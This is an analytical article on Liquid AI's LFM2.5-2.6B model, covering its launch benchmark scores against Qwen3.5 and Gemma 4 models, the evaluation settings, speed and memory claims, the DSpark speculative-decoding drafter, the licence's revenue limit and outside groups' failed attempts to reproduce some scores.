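The gains also depend on the harness. When Xu and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B to fix software bugs, its score rose by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex, 6.2 in Pi and 4.8 in Claude Code, but only 0.6 in Qwen Code. Alibaba makes both Qwen Code and the Qwen models, so the model may already have been able to use Qwen Code well. If so, much of its improvement in the other harnesses came from learning to work with an unfamiliar program.

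This kind of training helps people who run LFM2.5-2.6B in OpenClaw, and a test in OpenClaw is the most relevant one for them. A score from that test probably overstates how well the model would do in a company's own harness. Pi is an intermediate case, because Liquid AI recommends it but doesn't name it as a training harness. Liquid AI hasn't published scores for the same tasks in familiar and unfamiliar harnesses, or from before and after this training stage.

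LFM2.5-2.6B's launch scores don't show an obvious advantage on tests run in OpenClaw, which was used in its training. Compared with Qwen3.5-4B, it scores 2.4 points higher on BrowseComp+ and 3.0 points lower on PinchBench, both run in OpenClaw. It scores 0.6 points higher on Claw-Eval, for which Ye and colleagues built a separate harness. The tests differ in much more than the harness, so these scores can't rule out an advantage from training in OpenClaw.

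## The benchmark results published at launch

At launch, Liquid AI published scores on twelve benchmarks for LFM2.5-2.6B and four rivals, two of Google's Gemma 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The company measured all the scores itself. Higher scores are better, and all are out of 100 except AA-Omniscience, which runs from −100 to 100.

| Benchmark | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B | gemma-4-E4B | gemma-4-E2B |
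|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | −29.50 | −50.43 | −54.30 | −49.03 | −74.47 |
| AIME25 | 51.87 | 56.07 | 49.33 | 34.27 | 26.33 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.41 | 69.86 | 60.85 | 63.77 | 54.92 |
| IFBench | 59.17 | 56.47 | 48.40 | 39.24 | 34.08 |
| Multi-IF | 80.07 | 62.55 | 55.67 | 77.35 | 69.44 |
| IFStruct | 85.49 | 78.50 | 36.25 | 76.65 | 64.85 |
| BFCLv4 | 56.88 | 60.13 | 50.56 | 46.39 | 36.98 |
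| ToolSandbox | 77.83 | 76.44 | 75.55 | 65.00 | 52.40 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 5.67 | 5.15 | 5.45 | 4.12 | 3.35 |
| Claw-Eval average (EN) | 62.85 | 66.53 | 62.28 | 58.02 | 53.14 |
| PinchBench | 68.22 | 71.45 | 71.26 | 55.09 | 44.24 |
| BrowseComp+ (OpenClaw) | 26.89 | 27.23 | 24.46 | 15.90 | 8.31 |

In the launch post, Liquid AI described its model as "competitive with, and often outperforms, models nearly four times its size".

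### Knowledge: a lead that comes from declining

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions that usually only an expert could answer, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, created it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The model has no search tool, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is

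$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$, $p$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and $a$ is the number of questions the model declined.

The model card gives the two figures needed to work out the score. LFM2.5-2.6B answered 8.13% of the questions correctly, and its non-hallucination rate was 59.04%. Out of 100 questions, then:

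- It did not answer 100 − 8.13 = 91.87 correctly.
- Of those, it got 91.87 × (1 − 0.5904) ≈ 37.63 wrong.
- The index is 8.13 − 37.63 = −29.50.

The same calculation for all five models gives these outcomes per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| gemma-4-E2B | 6.4 | 80.8 | 12.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B | 8.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 |
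| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6 | 71.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.3 | 71.7 | 7.0 |

LFM2.5-2.6B leads because it abstains. Qwen3.5-9B answered 21.3% of the questions correctly, more than two and a half times as many as LFM2.5-2.6B, but scored −50.43 because it guessed at nearly all the others. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all five. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and calculate that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they first tested.

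Abstaining is still a skill. Gemma-4-E4B got about as many questions right as LFM2.5-2.6B but gave 20 more wrong answers per 100. LFM2.5-2.6B's lead over Qwen3.5-9B also doesn't depend much on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point instead of a whole one. LFM2.5-2.6B would still be ahead under that rule, and Qwen3.5-9B would overtake it only if the penalty were less than about 0.39 points.

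But the answers LFM2.5-2.6B does give are unreliable. Leaving partly correct answers aside, it was right in only 18% of the cases where it answered, compared with 23% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The labels in the model card show that Liquid AI used only the public part of the test. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the 6,000 questions and keeps the rest private. Developers could train on the public questions, but there is little sign that this generally distorts scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports an average difference of only 0.2 points between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in a revised version of the test.

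### Mathematics and code

AIME25 contains the 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 51.87%, higher than every other model in the comparison except Qwen3.5-9B. The problems have been public since early 2025, so any of the five models may have been trained on them.

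LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest websites and runs the model's code to check it. LFM2.5-2.6B trails Qwen3.5-9B by 10.5 points on this benchmark, its largest deficit in the table. Contest problems need only a short, self-contained program, so the scores are weak evidence of agentic coding ability. Liquid AI advises against using the model for agentic coding, and none of the twelve benchmarks is devoted to it.

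### Instruction following, including Liquid AI's own test

LFM2.5-2.6B came first in all three tests of instruction following. IFBench gives the model a request with a condition that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. Its conditions are new because, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), most models had overfitted to the small set used in earlier tests. Liquid AI's later benchmarking suite runs IFBench with 300 prompts and five attempts at each, according to the company's *IFBench* documentation. Multi-IF, created at Meta, uses three-turn conversations in several languages. Each turn adds checkable instructions, and the model has to keep following the earlier ones.

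IFStruct is Liquid AI's own benchmark, published on 30 June 2026, five weeks before the model's release. Each of its 2,000 prompts asks for data in JSON or YAML, a similar format. A typical prompt asks for exactly three poetry anthologies, each with a title, an editor and a list of three or four poems. A program checks the fields, data types, permitted values and number of items. It does not assess the content, but a single extra field fails the whole answer. Correct structure matters for agents because a tool call with a missing or invented field may not run.

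All-or-nothing scoring can make a model look much worse than it does on other tests of the same skill. Qwen3.5-4B scored 36.25% on IFStruct, compared with 64.85% for gemma-4-E2B, but the two models were within about 3.5 points of each other on two other tests of structured output reported in Liquid AI's *IFStruct*. One repeated error, such as adding a comment where the prompt forbids it, could account for many of Qwen3.5-4B's failures.

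The skill is also easy to train. Liquid AI trained its 350-million-parameter model with reinforcement learning on a separate set of IFStruct prompts, which raised the model's score from 21.10% to 44.90%. The model gained 11.9 and 2.2 points on the other two tests, so part of the improvement was specific to IFStruct. Liquid AI doesn't say whether it used such prompts to train LFM2.5-2.6B, but even if it didn't, it had defined what counts as good structured output while developing the model. The IFStruct win is therefore weaker evidence than the wins on IFBench and Multi-IF, which other organizations designed.

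### Tool use

BFCLv4 is the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For simple calls, a program compares the structure of the model's call with the expected one, as *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* explains, so differences in spacing don't matter. The newer parts have the model search the web or store and retrieve information over several steps. According to EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, the documentation for a tool that runs benchmarks, the overall score is

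$$0.4 \times \text{agentic} + 0.3 \times \text{multi-turn} + 0.1 \times (\text{live} + \text{non-live} + \text{hallucination})$$

The live part uses functions that users contributed, and the non-live part uses functions that experts selected. The hallucination part tests whether the model avoids calling a tool when none fits the request. Searching, memory and long conversations together count for 70% of the score, so Qwen3.5-9B's 3.3-point lead could come from any of several skills. Liquid AI doesn't publish separate scores for each part.

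Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests models on tools whose results depend on earlier actions. For example, a tool for sending messages might fail until the model has switched on the phone's mobile connection. Another language model plays the user, and the score reflects how well the tested model reaches a series of intermediate and final milestones. LFM2.5-2.6B came first with 77.83, only 1.4 points ahead of Qwen3.5-9B.

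In τ³-Bench Banking, the model acts as a customer support agent for a fictional bank. The benchmark, from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), has 97 tasks and a library of 698 documents about the bank's products and rules. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. Some tools appear only in the documents, so the agent must find the right page before it can use them. An average task requires about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls. The agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

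LFM2.5-2.6B came first here too, with 5.67% against 5.15% for Qwen3.5-9B, but the two are effectively tied because the difference is about half a task out of 97. The scores are consistent with four attempts per task, which would mean 22 successes in 388 attempts for LFM2.5-2.6B and 20 for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Longer agent tasks

The 300 tasks in Claw-Eval include scheduling, work across several office services and consultations with a simulated client. About a third involve images or video, which LFM2.5-2.6B can't process, and Liquid AI doesn't say which tasks it ran. "EN" probably means the English versions, since *Reward Engine* (2026) mentions tasks that exist in two languages.

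The Claw-Eval average gives models more credit than a pass rate would, because part of it is for robustness, meaning recovery from tool errors. Ye and colleagues injected no tool errors in their main runs, and in that case their formula gives every model full marks for robustness. Even a safe attempt that achieves nothing earns those marks, so a score of 62.85 doesn't mean that LFM2.5-2.6B finished 63% of its tasks. Ye and colleagues also report how often a model passes the same task three times in a row, which is more relevant to someone running an agent unattended, but Liquid AI published no such figure.

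PinchBench gives an OpenClaw agent everyday jobs such as scheduling a meeting, sorting email or summarizing a document. Python programs check facts such as whether a file exists. PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* explains that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, judges qualities such as completeness. PinchBench had 23 tasks in February 2026, but Liquid AI doesn't say which version it used. If it used one with 23 tasks, each task is worth 4.3 points, so Qwen3.5-4B's 3-point lead is less than one task. Ye and colleagues also criticize PinchBench for testing the model and the harness together, which makes it impossible to tell how much of a score is due to the model. This matters here because LFM2.5-2.6B was trained in OpenClaw, the harness PinchBench uses.

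BrowseComp+, introduced in *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), tests how well an agent does research. It has 830 questions with short but hard-to-find answers, and it replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The agent searches the collection, and another model checks its final answer against the correct one. Most of the difficulty is in searching. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an older Alibaba model, all the relevant documents, it answered 83% of the questions correctly. When it had to search for them itself, it never got above 12%, and it ran only about one search per question on average.

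LFM2.5-2.6B scored 26.89%, 0.3 points behind Qwen3.5-9B, a difference of about three questions out of 830. It scored about 11 points higher than gemma-4-E4B, which got 15.90%, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Test settings and recommended settings

Liquid AI ran all five models in vLLM, a program normally used to run models on servers. A footnote to the launch post gives the temperature and the maximum length of a reply:

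| Benchmark | Temperature | Output limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 | 0.001 | 4,096 |
| ToolSandbox | 0 | 1,024 |
| τ³-Bench Banking, Claw-Eval | 0 (Qwen models: 0.6) | none |
| PinchBench | 0.6 | 8,192 |
| The other seven | 0.6 | 32,768 |

None of these settings matches Liquid AI's advice to users. The model card recommends a temperature of 0.1, a top-k of 50 (the software considers only the 50 most likely tokens) and a repetition penalty of 1.1. The launch footnote mentions neither top-k nor a repetition penalty. The sample code in the Hugging Face announcement, published the same day, uses a temperature of 0.2, a top-k of 80 and a repetition penalty of 1.05.

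The difference between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.1 is large. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60% and "Wednesday" 40%, it would pick "Tuesday" 66% of the time at a temperature of 0.6 and 98% of the time at 0.1. Because the temperature and the repetition penalty also affect doom loops, the recommended settings could produce better or worse scores than the published ones.

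Liquid AI raised the temperature for the Qwen models on τ³-Bench Banking and Claw-Eval because they got stuck in loops at temperature 0. That was fair to its rivals, but the footnote lists no such exception for BFCLv4 and ToolSandbox, where the Qwen models apparently ran at or near 0. If they looped there as well, they would have hit the output limit and failed. This could explain why Qwen3.5-9B lost by 1.4 points on ToolSandbox.

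The 1,024-token limit on ToolSandbox also favours models that reason briefly. LFM2.5-2.6B was evidently able to fit its reasoning within that limit. Liquid AI doesn't say whether the other models reasoned before answering, or how often any model reached the limit.

### Competing with a model nearly four times its size

Liquid AI compares the models by total parameters:

| Rival | Total parameters | Size relative to LFM2.5-2.6B | Benchmarks LFM2.5-2.6B wins |
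|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | 1.7 times | 10 of 12 |
| gemma-4-E2B | 5.1 billion | 1.9 times | 12 of 12 |
| gemma-4-E4B | 8 billion | 3.0 times | 11 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 billion | 3.6 times | 6 of 12 |

The Gemma models have more parameters than their names suggest. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective", and Google's effective sizes, roughly 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, leave out some of the embeddings. Besides the usual embedding table, these models have extra embeddings for every token at every layer. The extra embeddings hold billions of parameters, but the model looks up only the few rows it needs for the current token, so they add little computation and can stay in slower storage.

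Total parameters are the right measure of download size, but effective parameters are more useful for comparing the work a phone does per token. LFM2.5-2.6B beats gemma-4-E2B on all twelve benchmarks, which is still a good result, but the two models are about the same size by effective parameters. Gemma-4-E4B is only about one and a half times as large as LFM2.5-2.6B by that measure, compared with three times by total parameters.

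Qwen3.5-9B is the only rival close to four times the size of LFM2.5-2.6B. The smaller model wins six benchmarks against it and loses six. It wins by 7 to 21 points on AA-Omniscience, Multi-IF and IFStruct, by 2.7 points on IFBench, and by margins too small to mean much on ToolSandbox and τ³-Bench Banking. It loses by 10.5 points on LiveCodeBench and by 3 to 4.2 points on four other benchmarks, while its loss on BrowseComp+ is effectively a tie.

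Liquid AI's own results support the description "competitive", but more strongly for some skills than for others. LFM2.5-2.6B is clearly better than Qwen3.5-9B at following precise instructions and roughly level with it on tool use. On the longer agent tasks, which matter most for a model marketed as an agent, LFM2.5-2.6B is slightly behind Qwen3.5-9B on all three benchmarks, two of which ran in a harness used in its training. Qwen3.5-4B, at less than twice the size of LFM2.5-2.6B, is about as good at those tasks.

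### Low scores on the hardest tests

On τ³-Bench Banking, LFM2.5-2.6B and both Qwen models fail about 94 attempts in 100, so matching a larger model here means little. A bank couldn't let any of the five small models handle its customers' accounts unsupervised. The benchmark is hard for large models too. The leading models that Shi and colleagues tested in March 2026 scored at most 25.5%, and only 39.7% when the prompt included the necessary documents. Larger models have improved quickly since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed a top score of 51.3% in December, nine times that of LFM2.5-2.6B.

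The 26.89% on BrowseComp+ is harder to interpret because Liquid AI doesn't name the retriever, the search program that finds documents for the agent. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a simple keyword search and 70.1% with a better retriever. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6% to 35.4%. If Liquid AI used a strong retriever, part of the 26.89% is due to that program. The agent got nearly three out of four questions wrong, but the questions were designed to be much harder than most that a phone's owner would ask.

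PinchBench's tasks are closer to everyday use, and several resemble the calendar errand. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 68.22, missing almost a third of the available points on the kind of work Liquid AI recommends it for.

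## Speed, memory and licence

Qwen3.5-4B handles the longer agent tasks about as well as LFM2.5-2.6B, so the case for the smaller model depends in large part on its speed and memory use. Liquid AI published the speeds below at launch. The last column shows the figures it gave in May for the larger LFM2.5-8B-A1B.

| Hardware | LFM2.5-2.6B, tokens per second | LFM2.5-8B-A1B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
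| Apple M5 Max | 220 | 253 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 113 | 146 |
| Phone | 30 | about 30 |
| NVIDIA H100, many requests at once | almost 15,000 | 18,500 |

Liquid AI's 8B model is faster than LFM2.5-2.6B on both laptop chips because it uses only 1.5 billion parameters per token. Liquid AI calls LFM2.5-2.6B the fastest model it tested, so that comparison can't have included the 8B model. But the 8B model needs up to 6 GB of memory and is weaker at using tools, scoring about 49 on BFCLv4, compared with 56.88 for LFM2.5-2.6B.

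Liquid AI gives detailed settings only for the H100 test. It ran the model in SGLang at 16 bits per parameter, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of up to 256. It replaced each finished request immediately, so the GPU was always busy. A rate of 15,000 tokens per second is about 1.3 billion tokens a day, as the company says.

An agent's requests are often much longer than these. A request with 65,536 tokens of context needs about 1.07 GB for its KV cache, so an 80 GB H100 can hold only about 70 such requests at once, and total output would be much lower.

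Liquid AI's launch text lists all three laptop and phone speeds under "CPU inference", but doesn't give the quantization, the context length or the phone model. You can infer some of the missing details from how decoding uses memory.

### Why memory limits the speed

To generate one token, the processor has to fetch every parameter of a dense model from memory, but it does only about two arithmetic operations with each. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-DSpark*, the company explains that moving the weights causes most of the delay. When a device serves one user, this sets a ceiling:

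$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can fetch from memory per second. Prefill doesn't have the same speed limit as token generation, because the processor fetches each parameter once and uses it for many prompt tokens.

In *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*, the outside developer KikoCis measured both phases on a Mac's GPU with the model stored at different precisions. The number in each format's name is roughly its bits per parameter. The last column is file size times decode speed, which approximates the data read per second.

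| Format | File size | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second | Size × decode speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 5.40 GB | 1,942 | 34.8 | 188 GB/s |
| Q8_0 | 2.88 GB | 1,731 | 49.6 | 143 GB/s |
| Q6_K | 2.22 GB | 1,616 | 60.0 | 133 GB/s |
| Q5_K_M | 1.94 GB | 1,538 | 84.3 | 164 GB/s |
| Q4_K_M | 1.67 GB | 1,700 | 96.2 | 161 GB/s |
| Q3_K_M | 1.37 GB | 1,552 | 87.7 | 120 GB/s |

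The Q4_K_M file is 3.2 times smaller than the F16 file and decodes 2.8 times as fast, but its prefill is slightly slower. This is expected if memory limits decoding and arithmetic limits prefill.

The last column varies by a factor of about 1.6, whereas it would be constant if memory were the only limit on decoding. Q3_K_M is slower than the larger Q4_K_M, probably because the processor needs extra time to unpack heavily compressed parameters. Multiplying size by speed is therefore a rough check.

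The developer mlboydaisuke converted Liquid AI's model to Apple's Core AI software and compared two versions that both store most of the model in 8 bits. The first version, which is 3.2 GB, keeps the table used to choose the next token at 16 bits. The second reads that table in 8 bits, which reduces the data read per token by about 0.26 GB. This should make it about 9% faster, and mlboydaisuke measured a gain of 8.6%.

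### What the launch figures probably measured

Liquid AI says the model stayed under 2.5 GB on the laptop chips, so it can't have been the 16-bit or 8-bit version. The weights alone take up 5.40 GB at 16 bits and 2.87 GB at 8 bits, according to bartowski's *LiquidAI_LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*. Liquid AI probably used Q4_0, a 4-bit format that takes up 1.60 GB. It used that format in its 2025 speed tests, according to its *LFM2-8B-A1B*, and ran them in llama.cpp, a program for running models on consumer hardware.

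With that file, the M5 Max figure implies

$$1.60\ \text{GB} \times 220\ \text{per second} = 352\ \text{GB per second}$$

This is plausible for the chip's GPU. In August, Liquid AI ran the 16-bit model on the GPU of the older M4 Max at 61 tokens per second, which works out at 329 GB per second.

It is much less plausible for the CPU. The litert-community account on Hugging Face ran a 4-bit version of the model on an M4 Max's CPU alone and got 43.7 tokens per second. mlboydaisuke ran another 4-bit version on the same chip's GPU and got 139.2. Different software explains some of that gap, but one chip generation is unlikely to have made the CPU five times faster.

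So the 220 tokens per second probably came from the GPU, despite the "CPU inference" label. LFM2.5-VL-3B, a model for images and text, is built on the same pre-trained network. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* lists nearly the same speeds for it, 228 and 116 tokens per second, but labels them "On-device inference".

The Ryzen figure could have come from the chip's CPU or its GPU. Liquid AI had used the CPU to test an earlier 1.2-billion-parameter model, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*.

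Most laptops will be slower than these two. The standard M5 chip has a memory bandwidth of 153 GB per second, Apfelpatient reports, so it could generate at most about 95 tokens per second with the 1.60 GB file.

The phone figure is believable but may be optimistic. LFM2-2.6B, the 2025 model, reached 30 to 34 tokens per second on a Galaxy S25. But Liquid AI reports 20 tokens per second for LFM2.5-VL-3B on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, even though that model was slightly faster than LFM2.5-2.6B on both laptop chips, so the phone or the settings must have been different. The litert-community account also measured about 20 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. It used the CPU because current GPU software for phones doesn't support the model's mix of layers in LiteRT format. At 20 tokens per second, 300 tokens of reasoning take 15 seconds.

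The recommended repetition penalty may also slow the model down. The user thiagottjv reported on the discussion page of Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF* that switching it off gave 25% more tokens per second in llama.cpp. Liquid AI doesn't say whether the penalty was on during its speed tests.

### Does it fit in 2.5 GB?

Liquid AI publishes the model in its native format, which suits GPU servers and further training, and in three formats for local use: GGUF for llama.cpp, MLX for Apple's chips, and ONNX for many kinds of hardware. The 4-bit files use an average of more than 4 bits for each of the model's 2.69 billion parameters because they also store scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

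A running model also needs its KV cache, which takes 16 KiB per token at 16 bits per number. With the 1.60 GB file, the total is:

| Context in tokens | KV cache | Weights and cache |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.07 GB | 1.67 GB |
| 32,768 | 0.54 GB | 2.14 GB |
| 65,536 | 1.07 GB | 2.67 GB |
| 131,072 | 2.15 GB | 3.75 GB |

Memory use therefore reaches the 2.5 GB limit at about 55,000 tokens, or sooner, since the software also needs working memory. The launch claim is true for a moderate context but not for the full 128K window that Liquid AI advertises alongside it. The sample llama.cpp command in Liquid AI's documentation sets a context of only 4,096 tokens, which fits easily.

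The model card's settings for two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, specify the full 131,072-token context. Someone who uses those settings on a device with 2.5 GB of memory to spare could run out in the middle of a long task.

KikoCis suggests storing the cache in 8 bits, which roughly halves its size, though the total for a full window would still be about 2.7 GB. A 4-bit cache would reduce the total to about 2.1 GB, but could make the model less accurate at retrieving details from the text. Liquid AI doesn't mention using either. For the full window, KikoCis recommends a device with 6 GB available, which also leaves room for a higher-precision version of the weights.

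### DSpark: drafting several tokens at once

While the processor waits for parameters to arrive from memory, much of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Speculative decoding uses that capacity to check several tokens at once. On 20 August 2026, Liquid AI released a companion model for this purpose, LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark, with about 328 million parameters. According to the model card, it makes decoding about 2.6 times as fast "with exactly the same outputs".

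Suppose LFM2.5-2.6B has written "The next meeting" and is about to tell the phone's owner when it is. One cycle has three steps:

1. **Draft.** The small model proposes the next nine tokens. It works from internal results that the large model has already computed, and estimates all nine positions in one pass. A small extra component then adjusts each choice to fit the token before it. The draft might begin "is on Tuesday at ten".
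2. **Check.** The large model processes the whole draft in one pass, which gives its own preferred token at every position. It agrees with "is", "on", "Tuesday" and "at", but after "at" it prefers "noon".
3. **Accept.** The software keeps the four matching tokens, replaces "ten" with "noon" and discards the rest of the draft, which was written to follow "ten". The next cycle starts after "noon".

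The large model has produced five tokens while reading its weights only once. If all nine drafted tokens had matched, the same pass would have produced ten.

The output stays the same because every token the software keeps is the one the large model would have produced after the same text. "Tuesday" stays only because the large model also ranks it first at that point. A poor draft wastes time but doesn't change the answer. In practice, checking several tokens together can slightly change the rounding, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the software might occasionally pick the other one.

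This argument applies at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, including the recommended 0.1, the software doesn't always pick the likeliest token. The usual method then accepts a drafted token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

where $p$ is the large model's probability for the token and $q$ is the drafter's. Suppose the large model gives "Tuesday" 60% and "Wednesday" 40%, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The software accepts a drafted "Tuesday" three times in four, so "Tuesday" appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases. It always accepts a drafted "Wednesday", and also uses "Wednesday" whenever it rejects "Tuesday", which makes 20% + 20% = 40%. The large model's probabilities are preserved exactly, but two runs can still produce different text, as they can without a drafter. Liquid AI's post explains only the temperature-0 case, and the company measured the speeds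 at that temperature.

The post gives average speeds over five sets of mathematics, coding and conversation prompts. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark* gives the tokens per cycle on the M4 Max.

| | H100 | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second without DSpark | 323 | 61 |
| Tokens per second with DSpark | 864 | 139 |
| Speed-up | 2.67 times | 2.27 times |
| Tokens per cycle | 4.81 | 4.42 |

The speed-up is smaller than the number of tokens per cycle because drafting and checking take extra time. Each cycle takes about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary decoding step on the H100 and 1.9 times as long on the M4 Max. The model card gives a speed-up of "about 2.6 times" for both chips, which is right for the H100 but too high for the M4 Max.

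DSpark cut the time for function calls on the M4 Max by an average of 57%, which is the more useful result for an agent.

Both laptop tests used the 16-bit version of the model, which takes 5.4 GB. On the same chip, mlboydaisuke's 4-bit version reached 139 tokens per second without a drafter, the same speed in far less memory. Unlike DSpark, quantization can reduce accuracy. A user can combine the two, but Liquid AI hasn't published a speed for the combination or for any phone. I expect DSpark to give a smaller speedup on a 4-bit model, which already spends less time reading from memory.

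Liquid AI calls the extra memory "minimal". Its *LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark-GGUF* lists drafter files of 664 MB at 16 bits and 191 MB at about 4 bits, and the smaller one shortens the accepted runs by only 3%. The drafter reuses the large model's embeddings, which keeps the files small, but it has five attention layers of its own. If these layers store keys and values for the whole context, as such layers normally do, they need another 10 KiB per token, or about 1.3 GB for a full window.

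DSpark helps less when a server handles many requests at once, because the GPU is already sharing each read of the weights between users and has little idle capacity left for checking drafts. For LFM2.5-2.6B, the benefit disappears at around 128 simultaneous requests. DSpark is designed to drop unpromising draft tokens in such cases, but Liquid AI left that feature off because it lost more than it saved.

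### What the licence allows

The LFM Open License v1.0 covers the model. Its full text, in Liquid AI's *LFM License*, is based on Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive software licence. The most important addition is Section 5, which bars companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more from using the model commercially unless they buy a separate licence. Liquid AI doesn't publish a price for that licence. These terms contradict the launch post, in which Liquid AI says developers can "download, fine-tune, and deploy without restrictions".

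The limit applies to commercial use, defined as any use for "direct or indirect commercial advantage or monetary compensation", so a company that uses the model only to manage its employees' calendars may also need a licence. It counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, including any owner with at least half the shares, so a small subsidiary of a large company doesn't qualify for free use.

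A company below the revenue limit can sell products that contain the model, to any number of users, and keep its fine-tuned versions private. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any changed files. Non-profit organizations are exempt from the revenue limit for research and other non-commercial work. A company that grows past the limit must buy a licence or stop its commercial use. If it does neither, its existing licence ends automatically and it must delete every copy.

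Liquid AI's licence guide, last updated on 15 October 2026, says that large companies may test the models internally without paying. The licence itself has no explicit exception for this, so a cautious company might want written permission. The guide also says that the limit applies separately to each customer. If a start-up sells an app containing LFM2.5-2.6B to a large bank, the start-up's free licence doesn't cover the bank's commercial use.

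The limit can also affect text the model writes. An intern asked on Liquid AI's model page about reasoning examples generated with LFM2.5-2.6B to train another model. The reply was that if the intern had generated them for a company above the limit, the company would need a commercial licence to use them outside research or testing.

"Without restrictions" is therefore nearly true for individuals and small companies, but wrong for large ones. The same goes for the launch post's "free inference". A large company pays no per-token charge to a cloud provider, but it must pay Liquid AI to use the model in its business.

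## August and September 2026: outside tests and user reports

In August, a group posted on LFM2.5-2.6B's Hugging Face page that it was trying to reproduce the scores of all five models in Liquid AI's launch table. It had found two large mismatches and asked the company for the exact settings behind the published scores.

### A lower score on tool calling

The first mismatch was on BFCLv4, the function-calling benchmark. The group ran all 5,217 items with Liquid AI's public testing software and got a valid result for every one. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 49.43%, compared with the published 56.88%.

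In the launch table, LFM2.5-2.6B leads Qwen3.5-4B by 6.3 points on this test, but with the group's lower score it would trail by 1.1 points. That comparison isn't fair, though, because the group posted no result for Qwen3.5-4B, whose score might also fall in the group's setup.

The group suggested temperature as a possible cause. Liquid AI's software sets the temperature to 0.001, but the version of vLLM it specifies raises any positive temperature below 0.01 to 0.01. This change is probably too small to explain a 7-point gap. If the model gives one token a probability of 51% and another 49%, it picks the first essentially every time at 0.001 and 98% of the time at 0.01. The difference disappears when the probabilities are further apart. If Liquid AI used the same version of vLLM for the launch, its own run also had a temperature of 0.01.

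A likelier cause is the handler, the code that turns the model's text into a call that the test can check. For example, a handler that expects JSON can miss a correct call in the model's default Python format. AI-Radar's *Small LLM and Tool-Calling Benchmark* describes a test in which an earlier LFM2.5 model's score rose from 0.640 to 0.880 after a fix to its handler. Google's gemma3 fell from 0.600 to 0.550 after a similar fix, perhaps because the test could now detect calls that the model shouldn't have made. BFCLv4 also includes web searches, whose results can change between runs.

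### One model, three scores

The second mismatch was on IFStruct, Liquid AI's own test of structured output. The group ran Qwen3.5-4B three times with the same parameters and random seeds, changing only the settings for the model's reasoning and for separating that reasoning from the answer. The model scored 86.00%, 61.50% and 16.00%, while Liquid AI had published a score of 36.25%.

A reasoning model writes its reasoning and its answer as one stream of text, with a marker between them. The testing software has to cut the text at the marker and pass only the answer to the checker. Suppose a prompt asks for the next meeting as JSON, with a title and a date, and the model gets it right. The result still depends on the cut:

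| What the checker receives | Result |
|---|---|
| The JSON alone | Pass |
| The reasoning followed by the JSON | Fail, because the text as a whole isn't valid JSON |
| Nothing, because the software took the whole reply for reasoning | Fail |

The last case can happen when a user switches reasoning off but leaves the separating code on. The model then writes no marker, and some software treats the reasoning as unfinished. Switching reasoning off can also change how well the model does the task, so part of the 70-point range may be a real difference in ability. The group didn't say which settings produced which score.

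All three scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the group used 200 of the 2,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, chance could move a score by a few points, but not by 70.

A score of 86.00% would put Qwen3.5-4B about level with LFM2.5-2.6B, which scored 85.49% in Liquid AI's run. The launch table instead shows a gap of 49 points, the largest between these two models on any benchmark. The group's results make that gap very weak evidence that LFM2.5-2.6B is better at structured output. They don't prove that Liquid AI cut the text in the wrong place, since the published score matches none of the group's three scores.

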